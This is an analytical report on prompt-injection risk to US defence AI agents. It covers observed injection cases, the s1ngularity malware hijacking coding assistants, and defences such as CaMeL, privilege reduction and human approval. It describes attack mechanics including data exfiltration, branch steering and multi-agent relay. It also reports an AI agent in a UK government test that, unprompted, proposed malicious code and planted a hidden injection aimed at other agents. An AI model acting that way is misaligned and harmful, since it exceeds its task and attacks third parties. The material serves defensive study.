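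The Department of War launched Agent Network on 25 June 2026, according to MeriTalk's *DOD Launches Agent Network for AI-Enabled Battle Management*. The first planned uses are military decision-making and predictive targeting. The department's release, *DOW Unleashes 'Agent Network' to Transform AI-Enabled Battle Management and Targeting*, names the Pacific, Southern and European commands as partners. It describes agents that continuously scan intelligence and operational systems and turn what they find into options for commanders "within seconds". The department promises rigorous testing "throughout development and fielding", so testing was not necessarily complete at launch. The release gives no demonstration results or number of users.

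Agent Network builds on technology from Palantir, the main software contractor for the Maven Smart System. Maven combines intelligence and sensor feeds and helps users identify targets and weigh their options. More than 100,000 personnel use it, according to Harper (2026), in *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*. That figure does not measure how many people use Agent Network or how exposed Maven is to prompt injection. Much of Maven's input consists of images and sensor readings, and hidden instructions matter only where an LLM reads the material. MeriTalk reports that the Pentagon's GenAI Task Force builds tools for units on Maven, but does not say which of those tools use an LLM.

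Other projects are at different stages. In November 2024, Scale AI introduced Defense Llama, a version of Meta's open-weight Llama 3 for planning and for analysing adversaries. The Army is still prototyping AI for its Next Generation Command and Control system, with the goal of "human decisions at machine speed", according to the U.S. Army's *Army teams with industry to refine AI potential supporting command and control*. Agents for more routine tasks are already in use. The Pentagon's Chief Technology Office said in a social media post that the task force had built more than 20 for sailors in Hawaii and helped automate tasks such as operational reporting and preparing briefings. A photograph in the post, taken on 21 July 2026, seemed to show an officer asking for an agent to "create a war", which a Pentagon official said meant a Weekly Action Report, according to IBTimes UK's *Pete Hegseth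 Under Fire After US Defence Department Caught Asking AI Chatbot* (2026).

The department says that Agent Network "does not autonomously select or strike targets". If that is true, an injected agent couldn't order a strike by itself, but it could influence the commander who does. A planted document might make the agent leave an option off the commander's list, exaggerate a threat or omit a report of civilians near a target.

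These systems are attractive because they are fast, but their speed leaves less time for checking. An article reposted by SoylentNews (2026) quotes the head of the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency as saying in March that Maven could produce 1,000 targeting recommendations an hour. It also says the 18th Airborne Corps reportedly used about 20 people to match the targeting output of a 2,000-person cell in the Iraq war. If 20 people had to review 1,000 recommendations an hour, they could spend 72 seconds on each. The article doesn't say that the corps worked at that rate, but 72 seconds would rarely be enough to read the underlying reports.

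The same agency head said that Maven would begin sending commands "100 percent machine-generated" intelligence by June, with no human involved in preparing or distributing it. The article appeared too early to show whether the agency carried out this plan. In Defense One's *Agentic-AI tools aim to give US commanders new target options ‘within seconds’* (2026), a defence intelligence security official who doesn't work on Agent Network said that keeping track of how every agent performs is already a major challenge.

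## What real attacks have been seen

Nearly all the attacks described so far were tests that researchers ran on their own accounts or on made-up documents. Defence planners also need to know whether anyone hostile is using prompt injection. As of early October 2026, researchers have published many demonstrations, and hostile text is easy to find on the web. Confirmed harm is rare, and the strongest example is open to dispute. There seems to be no publicly confirmed injection by a state, or against a defence or government user.

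### The cases behind the CIS warning

The Center for Internet Security (CIS) wrote in its March 2026 white paper for state and local governments that attackers are "already testing" injection to steal information and gain access to systems. It based this on public reporting. CIS also runs an information-sharing service for these governments, so it is well placed to hear of attacks on them, and it would probably have cited a confirmed case if it had one it could publish.

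Two of the paper's examples, stolen keys and an order to delete cloud resources, are easy to mistake for attacks with victims. Help Net Security's *Prompt injection tags along as GenAI enters daily government use* describes the theft of the keys as a demonstration. In it, a coding assistant read a documentation page with hidden instructions, then sent pieces of code and an Amazon cloud account key to an outside address. The coding tool, Antigravity, allowed connections to that address by default.

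In July 2025, an update to Amazon Q, an assistant for programmers, contained a prompt with instructions for the agent to delete files, shut down cloud servers and remove stored data. Amazon issued a patch two days later. Help Net Security reports the prompt but no actual deletions, so the case shows that a hostile prompt reached a real product, but any harm is unconfirmed.

Two more of the paper's examples are demonstrations. In GeminiJack, instructions in shared documents or calendar entries made Google's business search tool send data out, and Google separated two of its products in response. Morris II is a worm that spreads by email. An assistant stores a hostile message, later retrieves it while writing a reply, and sends out the message's instructions along with sensitive information. Demonstrations like these and EchoLeak show that a product was vulnerable when tested, but not whether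 anyone else had found the same flaw.

### Searches of the public web

Khodayari, Acharya and Zhang (2026) ran one of the first large searches of the web for planted instructions, reported in *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*. They searched about half of the October 2025 edition of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, covering 1.2 billion addresses on 24.8 million hosts (roughly, websites). They looked for 3,963 stock phrases, such as orders to disregard earlier instructions, and reviewed the matches to remove tutorials and news articles about prompt injection. That left 12,075 injections on 285 hosts, or about one in 87,000. Adding results from two search engines for internet-connected machines brought the total to 15,387 injections.

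Most of these injections didn't try to obtain secrets. About four in five were in content from the site's own operator, often in technical headers that browsers don't display. The table gives the purposes the researchers assigned. Some injections have more than one purpose, so the numbers add up to more than the total number of injections.

| Apparent purpose | Injections |
|---|---|
| Disrupting the AI system, usually by making it produce nonsense | 8,894 |
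| Protecting personal data or copyright | 4,093 |
| Exposing visitors that are bots | 3,096 |
| Overriding instructions for no clear purpose | 2,632 |
| Promoting a product, source or person | 1,521 |
| Stealing data | 13 |

Nine of the 13 attempts at theft targeted an assistant's standing instructions, and four targeted other secrets. Khodayari and colleagues also ran 5,200 trials in which 13 models summarised pages containing injections. Smaller models complied with the injections up to 8% of the time when they received a page as plain text. When the page kept its markup, compliance fell to between 0.2% and 1.1%, apparently because the markup helped the models distinguish the injection from their instructions.

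In April 2026, Google published a similar search of Common Crawl. Google searched for stock phrases, had Gemini classify the matches, and had people check the results. It found pranks, attempts to promote businesses, and traps meant to waste AI crawlers' time. It also found a few attempts to steal data, all crude, and few signs that anyone was using the methods researchers had published in 2025. The number of malicious cases rose by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026, but Google gives no starting figure, so the actual number of cases is unknown.

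Both searches are much better at finding amateurs than spies. A phrase search finds only attacks that use the phrases it looks for, so it would have missed EchoLeak's email, which read like a request to a colleague. Websites can also show different text to different visitors. According to Willison, when Ayush Paul got Claude to leak a user's details, his site showed the hostile instructions only to Claude's page-fetching software, so an ordinary crawler would have recorded a harmless page. Neither search covered email or shared files, which are the more likely routes into a government office.

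### Pranks, scams and people gaming the system

Unit 42, the research team of the security firm Palo Alto Networks, described 12 live cases in March 2026. The most elaborate was a scam advertisement for "military glasses", which Unit 42 had first reported in December 2025. The page contained 24 attempts to make an AI system approve the advertisement. Other sites had hidden instructions for AI agents to send $5,000 to a PayPal account or to buy a pair of running shoes.

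Unit 42 grades these cases by the attacker's intent, not by the outcome. One hidden comment contains a command for AI agents to delete their databases. Unit 42 therefore rates it "critical", although the command would work only if an agent had access to a database and obeyed. Google looked at similar commands and judged that most came from individuals running experiments or playing pranks, and were unlikely to work. Google's assessment seems more accurate. Unit 42 knows of no confirmed successful attack on an advertisement checker in actual use, and its parent company sells products that detect such text.

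Some of the newer cases look like the work of criminals. Infosecurity Magazine's *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* reports that the security firm Zscaler found two campaigns. One posed as software documentation to run a payment scam, and the other impersonated a cryptocurrency service. In both, the attackers first pushed their pages up the search rankings so that agents would be more likely to find them, an effort that pranksters would be unlikely to make.

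Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild* quotes researchers at Forcepoint, another security firm, who think that identical wording on several sites suggests organised tooling. This is weak evidence, because people also copy jokes. The most common wording in Khodayari and colleagues' collection appeared on 373 hosts and was only a request for random numbers.

Attackers have also aimed injections at the AI systems that defenders use. The network company Cloudflare reported in *Adversarial deception* (2026) that in March 2026 it found scripts on its own platform containing hidden instructions meant to mislead its AI detection system. This is the real-world counterpart of Pandey and Bhujang's experiment with security logs.

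Insiders also use prompt injection. Hidden prompts turned up in academic papers in 2025, placed there by authors who hoped a reviewer would give the paper to an AI system. These authors didn't have to break into anything, because they were expected to submit papers and the reviewer was obliged to read them. Unit 42 groups these papers with "hire me" lines in résumés as low-impact manipulation, but they may be the most useful precedent for a procurement office. They show that educated people with reputations to lose will try to manipulate an AI reader when they think one is judging their work, and a bidder for a government contract has more money at stake.

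In July 2026, an AI agent attempted a prompt injection during a UK government test. The UK AI Security Institute was running cyber evaluations with live internet access and the developers' cyber filters off. The agent, running on Claude Mythos 5, mistook a real software project for part of its task. It proposed a malicious code change to the project and posted a problem report containing a hidden injection aimed at any coding agent that might read it. No human had decided to write the injection. Willison quotes the institute as saying that the attempts failed and that, as far as it knows, nobody was harmed.

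### Confirmed harm

The clearest case with victims is s1ngularity, malware that spread in August 2025 through tampered versions of Nx, a set of programming tools. It checked each infected machine for AI coding assistants made by Anthropic, Google or Amazon. If it found one, it started the assistant with relaxed permission checks and had it search for passwords and keys. About 2,000 secrets and 20,000 files leaked from 225 victims, according to Help Net Security's *AI is giving attackers a head start, Microsoft warns* (2026).

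Whether this was prompt injection depends on how strictly one defines the term. The assistants followed instructions that their users had not given, but the malware was already running on the machine and could type commands to the assistant directly. It didn't need the model to mistake text in a document for an instruction, so a model that resisted every hostile document could still have followed the malware's commands. The published total also doesn't separate what the assistants found from what the malware might have collected without them. The case is good evidence that criminals will use a victim's own assistant against them, but it doesn't show much about how often an instruction hidden in a report succeeds.

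No comparable case of indirect injection, with a named victim and a measured loss, stands out in the public record.

### What state-backed hackers do with AI

In their Defense News warning, the officers conflated hackers' use of chatbots as tools with the injection of instructions into a victim's assistant, but each needs its own evidence.

Attackers' use of chatbots as tools is well documented. In its 2026 Digital Defense Report, which covers July 2025 to June 2026, Microsoft describes Chinese state actors using AI to look for vulnerabilities and Russian state actors using it to write their tools. North Korean groups use it to produce malware and to build false identities for remote IT workers. According to Help Net Security's summary, all of these uses prepare or speed up conventional attacks.

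Microsoft offers much less evidence on injection. According to Defense News, the 2025 edition was the first to report that adversaries were making more use of prompt injection against AI systems. The article doesn't say how many attacks there were or name a victim. The 2026 edition lists among its ten main takeaways that attackers are "already targeting AI as another attack surface", and says they can exploit it to run malicious commands and steal data (Microsoft, 2026). The takeaways don't include a count of injections either, or attribute any to a state. Microsoft does give figures for older methods such as phishing, which was the way in for 23% of the intrusions its responders investigated, up from 7% a year before.

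The difference in documentation may partly reflect where each kind of attack leaves evidence. A hacker who asks ChatGPT for help leaves a record with OpenAI, which can study the account, close it and publish a report. Emailing an injection to an official requires no account with the company that runs the official's assistant, so any evidence is in the victim's mailbox and in logs that the victim may never examine.

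Microsoft attributes the March 2026 compromise of Axios, a widely used programming package, to a state-sponsored group and lists it with North Korean activity. The s1ngularity attack also used tampered packages, and it reached its victims' AI assistants through them. A state that can compromise a package could probably do the same, but this is an inference about capability, and nothing in Microsoft's description of the Axios case suggests that the group tried to reach assistants.

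### Rare, or unseen?

The known government incidents involving AI that have reached the news were not prompt injections. TRT World's *Trump's acting cyber chief uploads sensitive files to public ChatGPT* describes a user's own mistake. In another case, an OpenAI agent broke into an Australian health statistics database from outside rather than misleading an official's assistant. Either successful injections against governments are rare, or they happen and nobody notices or publishes them.

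There are decent reasons to think such attacks are rare. Google argues that attackers weigh effort against benefit, and that injection used to be difficult and the hijacked systems unreliable. Easier methods also still work. Microsoft found a malicious browser extension that copied conversations with ChatGPT and DeepSeek from people at almost 10,000 organisations without having to fool a model. At the Pentagon, there has been little time for an attack, since GenAI.mil opened only in December 2025. Attackers are still interested in governments, which were the most heavily targeted sector in Microsoft's 2026 report, with 27% of attacks, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Microsoft*.

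The case that attacks have gone unseen is about as good. Help Net Security's *Microsoft details AI prompt abuse techniques targeting AI assistants* reports Microsoft's warning that prompt abuse can leave "little or no obvious trace" and can go unnoticed without proper logs. Governments are also slow to learn of incidents and to disclose them. Monitoring systems flagged the ChatGPT uploads in August 2025, but the public heard about them months later, through Politico. Whiteman, Gold and Saltman report in *‘Extreme concern’ over first known AI hack of a government system* that the Australian intrusion happened in June 2026 and the government learned of it in September, when OpenAI wrote to a public mailbox.

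A small calculation shows how much the silence can tell us. Let $n$ be the number of successful injections against government users, $d$ the chance that the victim detects one, and $r$ the chance that a detected one becomes public. If the cases are independent,

$$P(\text{no public case}) = (1-dr)^n$$

Suppose officials detect one in ten quiet leaks, and one in five of the detected leaks becomes public. These rates are guesses for illustration. After 50 successful attacks, there would still be a 36% chance that none had become public, and it would take about 150 to bring that chance below 5%. Suppose instead that the attacks delete records, so officials notice 90% of them, and half of those become public. The chance that none had become public would then be about 5% after five successful attacks.

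The lack of reports is fairly strong evidence against a series of destructive injections in government, but weak evidence against a few dozen thefts or distorted summaries. It is also better evidence about criminals than about spies, because criminals attack thousands of companies and security firms compete to publish what they find there. An intelligence service would target a few offices and stay quiet, and an armed force that caught it might well classify the discovery.

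Vendors could narrow the uncertainty by counting the injection attempts they catch against government customers. Microsoft should be able to do this. It says Microsoft 365 Copilot blocks or ignores the injections it detects, and O365Reports' *Detect and Block AI Prompt Injection Attacks in Emails with Microsoft Defender* (2026) describes a newer filter that stops them in incoming mail. Even a rough count would show whether anyone is attempting these attacks, though it would miss those that got past the filters.

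## Limiting what a deceived assistant can do

An agency can limit the damage from prompt injection without knowing how often attackers try it. It can assume that hostile documents will sometimes deceive the assistant despite training and filters, and use ordinary software to restrict what the assistant can do afterwards. An assistant without permission to send mail can't send any, whatever instructions a document contains. David C advises developers to plan for the worst an attacker could do with direct access to the assistant's tools, and to constrain those tools with safeguards that don't depend on an LLM.

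### Dropping to the sender's privileges

David C quotes a rule from an online exchange between Willison and Baibhav Bista. Under this rule, an LLM's privileges should drop to those of whichever party's text it is processing.

Suppose an official asks an assistant to summarise an email from a contractor. The contractor is allowed to write to the official, but not to search the official's mailbox, open the notes on rival bidders or send mail in the official's name. The surrounding software therefore turns off the assistant's search, file and mail tools before the email enters the context, so the assistant can only show text to the official. If the email contains a hidden instruction to send the notes to the contractor, the assistant may try to obey, but it will have no tool for opening the notes or sending them.

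Turning off the assistant's tools doesn't protect notes that are already in its context. If the official spent the morning discussing the rival bids in the same conversation, the assistant could still write details of the bids into the address of an image, as in EchoLeak. The software has to open the email in a fresh context and block outside images in the answer.

A context often holds text from several people. If $P(s)$ is the set of things that sender $s$ may do, the rule leaves the assistant with only the privileges that all $k$ senders share:

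$$P_{\text{allowed}} = P(s_1) \cap P(s_2) \cap \dots \cap P(s_k)$$

Reading a single email from a stranger thus reduces the assistant's privileges to those of a stranger. The privileges should stay reduced while the context contains the email or anything the model wrote after reading it, because a summary can pass on a hidden instruction.

The rule prevents some routine work if an agency applies it strictly. If the contractor asks for a meeting on Thursday, the assistant can't check the official's calendar, because the contractor isn't allowed to see it. Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025), in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, propose a somewhat looser principle. Once an agent has taken in untrusted text, that text must be unable to trigger an action with harmful consequences. The assistant could then look at the calendar, as long as hostile text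 couldn't make the assistant reveal or change anything there.

### Fixing the plan before reading

The best-known design of this kind is CaMeL (Capabilities for Machine Learning), which Debenedetti and colleagues at Google and ETH Zurich published in 2025. It uses two LLMs. A planning model receives the user's request and the tool descriptions, but never any outside text. A quarantined model with no tools processes the outside text.

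Suppose the official asks the assistant to find the new delivery date in the contractor's latest email and send it to Dana in logistics. The planning model writes a short program, which in simplified form looks like this:

```
email = get_latest_email(sender="contractor")
date  = quarantined_llm("Find the delivery date", email, Date)
send_email(to="dana", body=date)
```

An interpreter, which is ordinary software, then runs the program line by line. It fetches the email and gives it to the quarantined model, which has to return a date. A hidden instruction in the email may well fool the quarantined model. But the program has no step that searches for notes on rival bidders, and the instruction can't add such a step because the planning model never sees the email. At worst, the contractor can make the assistant send Dana the wrong date.

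A fixed plan doesn't protect the data that passes through it. Suppose the official asks the assistant to send the project schedule to the new contact named in the contractor's email. The plan has to take the address from that email, and a line planted there could supply the attacker's address instead. The interpreter would carry out the plan exactly as written and send the schedule to the attacker.

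CaMeL therefore attaches two tags to every value. *Sources* records where the value came from, and *Readers* records who may see it. Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLoT*, give the example of a calendar event. Its readers are the user and the people invited, and its description counts as trusted only if the user wrote it. When the program combines two values $x$ and $y$, the result should carry the restrictions of both:

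$$\mathrm{Readers}(x,y) = \mathrm{Readers}(x) \cap \mathrm{Readers}(y)$$

Before each tool call, the interpreter runs a policy, a small function that checks the tags and allows or blocks the call. A policy for email might allow a message only if the recipient is permitted to read everything in it. Only the project team is permitted to read the schedule, so the interpreter blocks the email to the attacker's address.

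CaMeL doesn't stop an assistant from misleading its user. If the official asks for a summary of the contractor's report, the quarantined model writes it, and a hidden instruction in the report can still make the model leave out the missed deadlines. The interpreter doesn't block this because none of the tool calls break its rules.

### What the protection costs

Debenedetti and colleagues tested CaMeL on AgentDojo, a benchmark of simulated agent tasks. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) summarises their finding that CaMeL stopped nearly all the attacks and that the agent performed its tasks about as well as one without it. Other researchers' tests in 2026 support the security claim but show a larger drop in task performance.

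*Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) tested five models with and without CaMeL, in systems where a central agent delegates work to specialised agents. On 112 multi-step professional tasks, CaMeL lowered the completion rate by 21.6 percentage points on average, and by 13.4 points for the two strongest models, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5. On a version of AgentDojo with 949 attack cases per model, CaMeL cut the average attack success rate from 12.9% to 0.2%.

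Nearly all of that improvement came from two older models. Without CaMeL, attacks succeeded 36.1% of the time on GPT-4.1 and 24.6% on Gemini 2.5 Pro, but only 1.5% on Fable 5 and never on GPT-5.5. On this evidence alone, an agency using GPT-5.5 with CaMeL would complete fewer tasks and get no added protection. But the benchmark's attacks may have been too weak for that model, and Peters-Gill and colleagues warn that stronger, adaptive ones could still succeed. The better argument for CaMeL is that an attacker who finds wording that fools a model still can't add a step to a finished plan.

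Peters-Gill and colleagues ran CaMeL without any data policies, so their figures show only the effect of fixing the plan. *SPA* (2026) describes a similar design and measures what data tracking adds. With a fixed plan alone, the agent completed 53.0% of its tasks and only 4 of 949 attacks succeeded, so the plan provided almost all the security in that test. With tracking turned on, no attack succeeded, but task completion fell by 24 points to 29.0%. In most of the lost tasks, the software had blocked text from an untrusted tool from entering a more sensitive one.

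Policies often block harmless work. When Nikolaou and colleagues ran CaMeL with its policies on AgentDojo's 97 tasks, without any attacks, a small Claude model completed 49. Another 22 failed because the model's plan didn't do what the user wanted, and the remaining 26 failed because the policies blocked them. A stronger model would write better plans but would still be subject to the same policies.

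Plans also fail because the planning model has to write code for output it can't see, so Peters-Gill and colleagues had to add an exact description of what each tool returns. Some requests can't be planned at all, such as "do whatever the contractor's email asks". *ToolFence* (2026) reports that CaMeL took significantly longer than filters and prompt-based defences, because the system has to write a program, rewrite it after errors and call the quarantined model.

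The loss of performance is greater still for agents that operate a computer by looking at its screen, because they normally decide on each click after seeing the result of the last. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) describes a planner that writes out every branch in advance. The system kept at most 57% of the performance of frontier models. It was also still vulnerable to "branch steering", in which a hostile page misleads the model that reads the screen, so the system takes a branch the attacker prefers. The attacker can't add a branch, but a branch included for a legitimate purpose may still lead to a malicious website.

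Researchers are trying to make possible some of the tasks that these limits rule out. *APPA* (2026) describes an agent that opens untrusted material in a disposable copy of itself, which can pass back only an answer of a fixed form. This keeps the material out of the main agent's context, so the main agent keeps its privileges. The survey *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026) describes policies that relax the rules in specified cases. "Endorsement" lets less trusted data influence a protected decision, and "declassification" lets restricted data out. Declassification in this sense is unrelated to lifting a government security classification, but an agency would need to decide just as carefully who may authorise it.

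### When one agent instructs another

Protecting each agent separately doesn't protect a group of them. Peters-Gill and colleagues built a system with a central agent, a database agent and a notification agent, all running CaMeL. They asked it to send a colleague a summary of job applications, and planted an instruction in the database. The central agent stored the summary without its planning model seeing it, as CaMeL requires. It then pasted the summary into its request to the notification agent, which treated the whole request as coming from its user. The notification agent's planning model read the planted instruction and emailed the applicants' details to an outside address.

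All the attacks that still succeeded against CaMeL in their tests worked this way. Peters-Gill and colleagues prove that, under mild assumptions, any hierarchy of two or more agents has this weakness if even one tool returns untrusted text. To fix it, they give agents separate channels for instructions and data, and have the interpreter reject any instruction that contains output from a tool. No attack then succeeded on any of the five models, and the completion rate fell by only another 3.2 points on average. With 949 cases per model, however, the true success rate could still be up to 0.4%.

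### Simpler patterns

CaMeL is the most elaborate of several designs that keep hostile text from influencing an assistant's decisions. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues, from universities and companies including IBM and Google, describe six such designs and apply them to ten uses, from customer service to medical advice.

| Pattern | How it works | What hostile text can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Action selector | The LLM picks from a fixed list of actions and never sees the results | Influence the choice, but only if it is in the user's request |
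| Plan then execute | The LLM fixes its list of tool calls before reading outside text | Change the content of a call, such as the body of an email |
| Map-reduce | A separate LLM reads each document and returns a restricted answer, such as yes or no | Falsify the answer about its own document |
| Dual LLM | A model with tools plans the work, and one without tools reads outside text | Change the values the second model returns |
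| Code then execute | The planning model writes a program, as in CaMeL | The same, except where a data policy blocks it |
| Context minimisation | The software removes the user's request before the model writes its answer | Act through any other text in the context |

Map-reduce would suit a procurement office. In the résumé experiments by Baxi and colleagues, one injected sentence moved a candidate up the ranking when a single model saw all ten résumés. With map-reduce, a separate model would read each bid and answer yes or no to each requirement, and ordinary code would count the answers. A dishonest bidder could still get a false "yes" for its own bid, but couldn't change the answers about its rivals. An evaluator could also check each "yes" against the bid, which is much easier than checking a ranking.

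The design patterns prevent an agent from doing arbitrary tasks. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues think general-purpose agents are unlikely to offer reliable guarantees while they depend on current LLMs. The products on GenAI.mil are general-purpose assistants, and public descriptions of the portal don't mention any of these patterns. The patterns would suit custom agents better, since each does one recurring job.

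### Controls outside the model

An agency that buys a finished assistant can't redesign it, but it usually controls the accounts, network connections and approvals around it. The Five Eyes agencies list dozens of such measures in the guidance that the Australian Signals Directorate published in May 2026. Fernandez of Fortinet Federal gave the reason for them at the Washington conference: "You can't expect the model to protect itself" (MeriTalk, 2026).

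The Five Eyes agencies want every agent to have its own cryptographic identity, listed in a registry, instead of using an employee's login. Administrators can then tell from the logs whether the employee or the agent took an action, and can cut off the agent without locking out the employee. This is hard to do for an assistant like Microsoft 365 Copilot, which works with its user's permissions.

**Least privilege** means giving a person or program only the access its task needs. The agencies add that the access should expire when the job is finished, and that software should check it at every request, not just when the agent starts. Fernandez also recommends dividing a job among several agents with different privileges, but the job-application experiment showed that this protects little if one agent pastes a vendor's text into its instructions to the next.

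**Outbound connections.** An administrator can allow an agent to contact only listed addresses and route its traffic through a gateway that records and can interrupt it. The addresses need to be chosen carefully, because EchoLeak got data out through an approved Microsoft service that forwarded requests. Blocking addresses also can't stop leaks through channels the agent needs for its work. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) notes that an injected agent with permission to send email can put stolen data in a plausible message. Preventing that requires checking where the message's contents came from, as CaMeL does.

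**Approval.** The agencies advise requiring a person's approval for actions where a mistake could do serious harm, such as resetting a system, opening an outside connection or deleting important records. They also advise holding any request to delete logs until a person has reviewed it. This would have stopped the patching agent in one of their scenarios from erasing the firewall logs.

Software can check for the approval step before the agent starts work. Nikolaou and colleagues, some of whom work at the Norwegian Defence Research Establishment, convert a CaMeL plan into a map of all the paths it could take and test the map against written rules. One of their rules for a security operations centre reads, in simplified form:

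$$\mathbf{AG}\big((\text{isolate host} \lor \text{block address} \lor \text{disable account}) \Rightarrow \text{approval requested}\big)$$

$\mathbf{AG}$ means "at every point on every path". If any path reaches one of the three actions without a request for approval, the software rejects the plan and asks the planning model to repair it. In a trial with seven unsafe plans, the method caught all seven and a simplified version of CaMeL caught one, but the comparison wasn't fair because the researchers had chosen rules that CaMeL can't express. The rule as written requires only that the agent request approval, so the system must still wait until somebody grants it.

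**Logging.** The agencies say agents should have no write access to their own logs. David C suggests logging the LLM's full input and output where necessary, along with its tool calls. The input is useful after an injection because it may be the only surviving copy of the hostile text. These logs grow very large, and on a government network they will contain the same sensitive material as the documents.

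**Stopping the agent.** Fernandez says that whoever is responsible for an agent needs a "kill switch". It should work from outside the agent, for instance by cancelling its credentials, because the agent may be unable to stop a malicious program it has started. Rehberger demonstrated this in August 2026 by attacking Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, which has an automatic checker that approves or refuses commands. According to Willison, the checker let a malicious program start and, in a few runs, then refused Claude's attempt to shut it down. This wasn't strictly a prompt injection, since Claude ran a booby-trapped file without following any hidden instruction, but an injected agent could run into the same problem. The Five Eyes agencies also want a way to restore a system to its last good state, which helps with altered records but can't recall data that has already left.

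Even with all these measures, the agencies advise organisations to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks. The NSA, which co-wrote the guidance, is part of the Pentagon. The following month, the Pentagon launched Agent Network, which is meant to support battle management and targeting.

### Ask Sage

Ask Sage, the product mentioned earlier, is the clearest public example of the US armed forces limiting what data a model can reach. The Army has awarded contracts worth at least $11 million to deploy it, according to Marine Corps Times. Users choose which Army data Gemini, Microsoft's Azure OpenAI service and other models may draw on for a given task. The product also isolates Army data from users' prompts and from outside sources, according to the article.

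If the product works as described, an injected model could expose only the data its user had given it access to. That is an improvement over an assistant that searches everything the user may read, but it depends on users setting narrow limits when broad ones would be more convenient. The claim about isolation is less clear. It probably refers to where the data is stored, because a model must have both the question and the data in its context to answer a question about Army data. Restricted access also can't stop a hostile document from distorting an answer based on the data the model is allowed to use.

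The evidence that the product works is weak. The article gives no source for its description of the restrictions, and one of the people it cites is Chaillan, the company's founder, who claimed that Ask Sage had stopped every attack. Caspi, who compared the arrangement to an insider locked in one room, is not an Army contractor, but he was explaining the principle and didn't report a test. He also advised organisations to limit what both the user and the assistant can reach.

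### A person in the loop, or too few people

US officials at the Washington conference on 21 October 2026 disagreed about how much of this work people can do. Ajay Phogat, the Customs and Border Protection adviser, wants a human always in the loop and said his agency was taking this approach. Rojas, of the Department of Agriculture, doubted there were enough staff, citing cutbacks and limited contract support. He would rather let the tools do the work and report back, while restricting their privileges and continuously monitoring the network.

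The two may disagree less than they appear to. MeriTalk doesn't report whether Phogat meant that a person should approve every step or only supervise the work. If an agent takes 300 steps a day and each approval takes 30 seconds, approving every step would take two and a half hours a day, but approving only the ten that could do serious harm would take five minutes. The Five Eyes agencies recommend something close to approving only the steps that could do serious harm.

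Approvals can also become less reliable when people are asked for too many. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues warn that tired or overloaded people will approve unsafe actions. Willison describes an experiment on this that Anthropic published in August 2026. Partway through a session, the company replaced one of the agent's requests for permission with a clearly dangerous command. Of 1,053 paid developers, only 13.6% refused it. Anthropic says that its automatic checker would have blocked 89%. The company was promoting the checker, and officials approving payments may behave differently from developers in a coding session. Still, the result gives some support to Rojas's doubts and counts against a policy that relies on a person approving actions all day.

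Monitoring, Rojas's alternative, can reveal an agent that contacts a strange address or opens files it has never used before, but the data may already be gone by then. It is even less likely to reveal that a summary is missing a paragraph, since the omission causes no unusual network activity. Reducing the agent's privileges doesn't depend on detecting the attack, and it takes staff time mainly during setup. An agency short of staff therefore has good reason to reduce privileges first and save its reviewers for the few actions it can't reverse.

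### The October 2026 incident practices

On 16 October 2026, NIST, the NSA and CISA issued ten voluntary practices for handling incidents with AI agents. The three agencies write "super intelligence" (SI) instead of "artificial intelligence" because an executive order requires it, according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices*. The practices are mainly for organisations that train or evaluate highly capable agents, but may also apply to those that deploy them.

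An injected assistant doesn't fit the central definition in the voluntary incident practices from NIST, NSA and CISA. The practices deal with "SI control incidents", in which an agent takes significant uninstructed actions that compromise its operator's rules or safeguards. The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices* reports that an action counts as uninstructed only if neither the operator nor "any adversarial source" directed the agent to take it. National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* (2026) concludes that actions produced by prompt injection count as instructed. An agent that sends out an official's files because of a hidden line in a PDF therefore hasn't caused a control incident, although it would have if it had decided to send them by itself.

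The exclusion makes some sense, because the agencies wanted to separate agents that depart from their task from agents that somebody attacked, and a procedure for attacks already exists. Nelson's slides for a NIST workshop in May, *800-61 and potential updates for AI cybersecurity incidents* (2026), list an AI system as a possible "victim or target" under the existing definition of a cybersecurity incident. NIST now plans to update its main guide to incident response, SP 800-61, and is considering a part on cybersecurity incidents involving AI systems, according to MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map*. Prompt injection would belong in that part. Until the update appears, an agency has a general procedure for attacks and a detailed one for agents that go wrong by themselves, but none written for an agent that an outsider has manipulated.

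ExecutiveGov's *NIST Identifies AI Incident Response and Security Gaps* reports that workshop participants doubted whether ordinary monitoring of networks, computers and logins would capture a prompt injection. They also warned that isolating one computer may not contain an agent that can reach many connected services. Cancelling the agent's credentials would be more effective.

Many of the October practices would help after an injection, whatever the incident is called. They include strict lists of permitted network addresses, logs that the agent can't alter, and decoys that reveal when an agent has left its permitted area. After an incident, the operator should preserve the evidence, cancel any credentials the agent used, and pause similar agents. Pausing similar agents may be the most important step for a department where hundreds of thousands of people use the same model, because a text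 that deceived one assistant may also be in other inboxes.

Some steps need adapting. Before restarting an agent, the operator should check that the strengthened controls would have caught the incident, for example by replaying it. An LLM's output varies from run to run, so a single replay of a hostile email that causes no harm proves little. The operator would have to repeat it many times, preferably with different wording, or confirm that a fixed rule now blocks the action whatever the model does. The practices concentrate on monitoring the model, the software around it, the host computer and the network. In the TechRadar opinion article *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, an executive of the security firm Mitiga objects that this list leaves out the identities and access tokens through which a deployed agent acts. His firm has a commercial interest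 in the subject, but the objection is sound for an office assistant. When the assistant runs on a vendor's servers, the agency may not see the model's records, but the agency's mail and file systems can still record which account opened what.

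## How defence planners weigh it against conventional cyber threats

Restricting an assistant's tools lowers the risk of prompt injection without removing it, and in a defence organisation an official has to formally accept the remaining risk. That official also has to weigh it against phishing, stolen passwords and disloyal staff, which have done harm for much longer and take the same money and people to counter.

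### Signing for the risk

Under the Risk Management Framework, a US defence system goes into service only after a named person accepts its risks. The system's owner works out how much harm a loss of confidentiality, integrity or availability would do, and chooses security controls to match, such as access limits and logging. Assessors check whether the controls work. An authorising official then reads the results and decides whether the system may operate. By signing, that official accepts the residual risk, which is the risk that remains with the controls in place.

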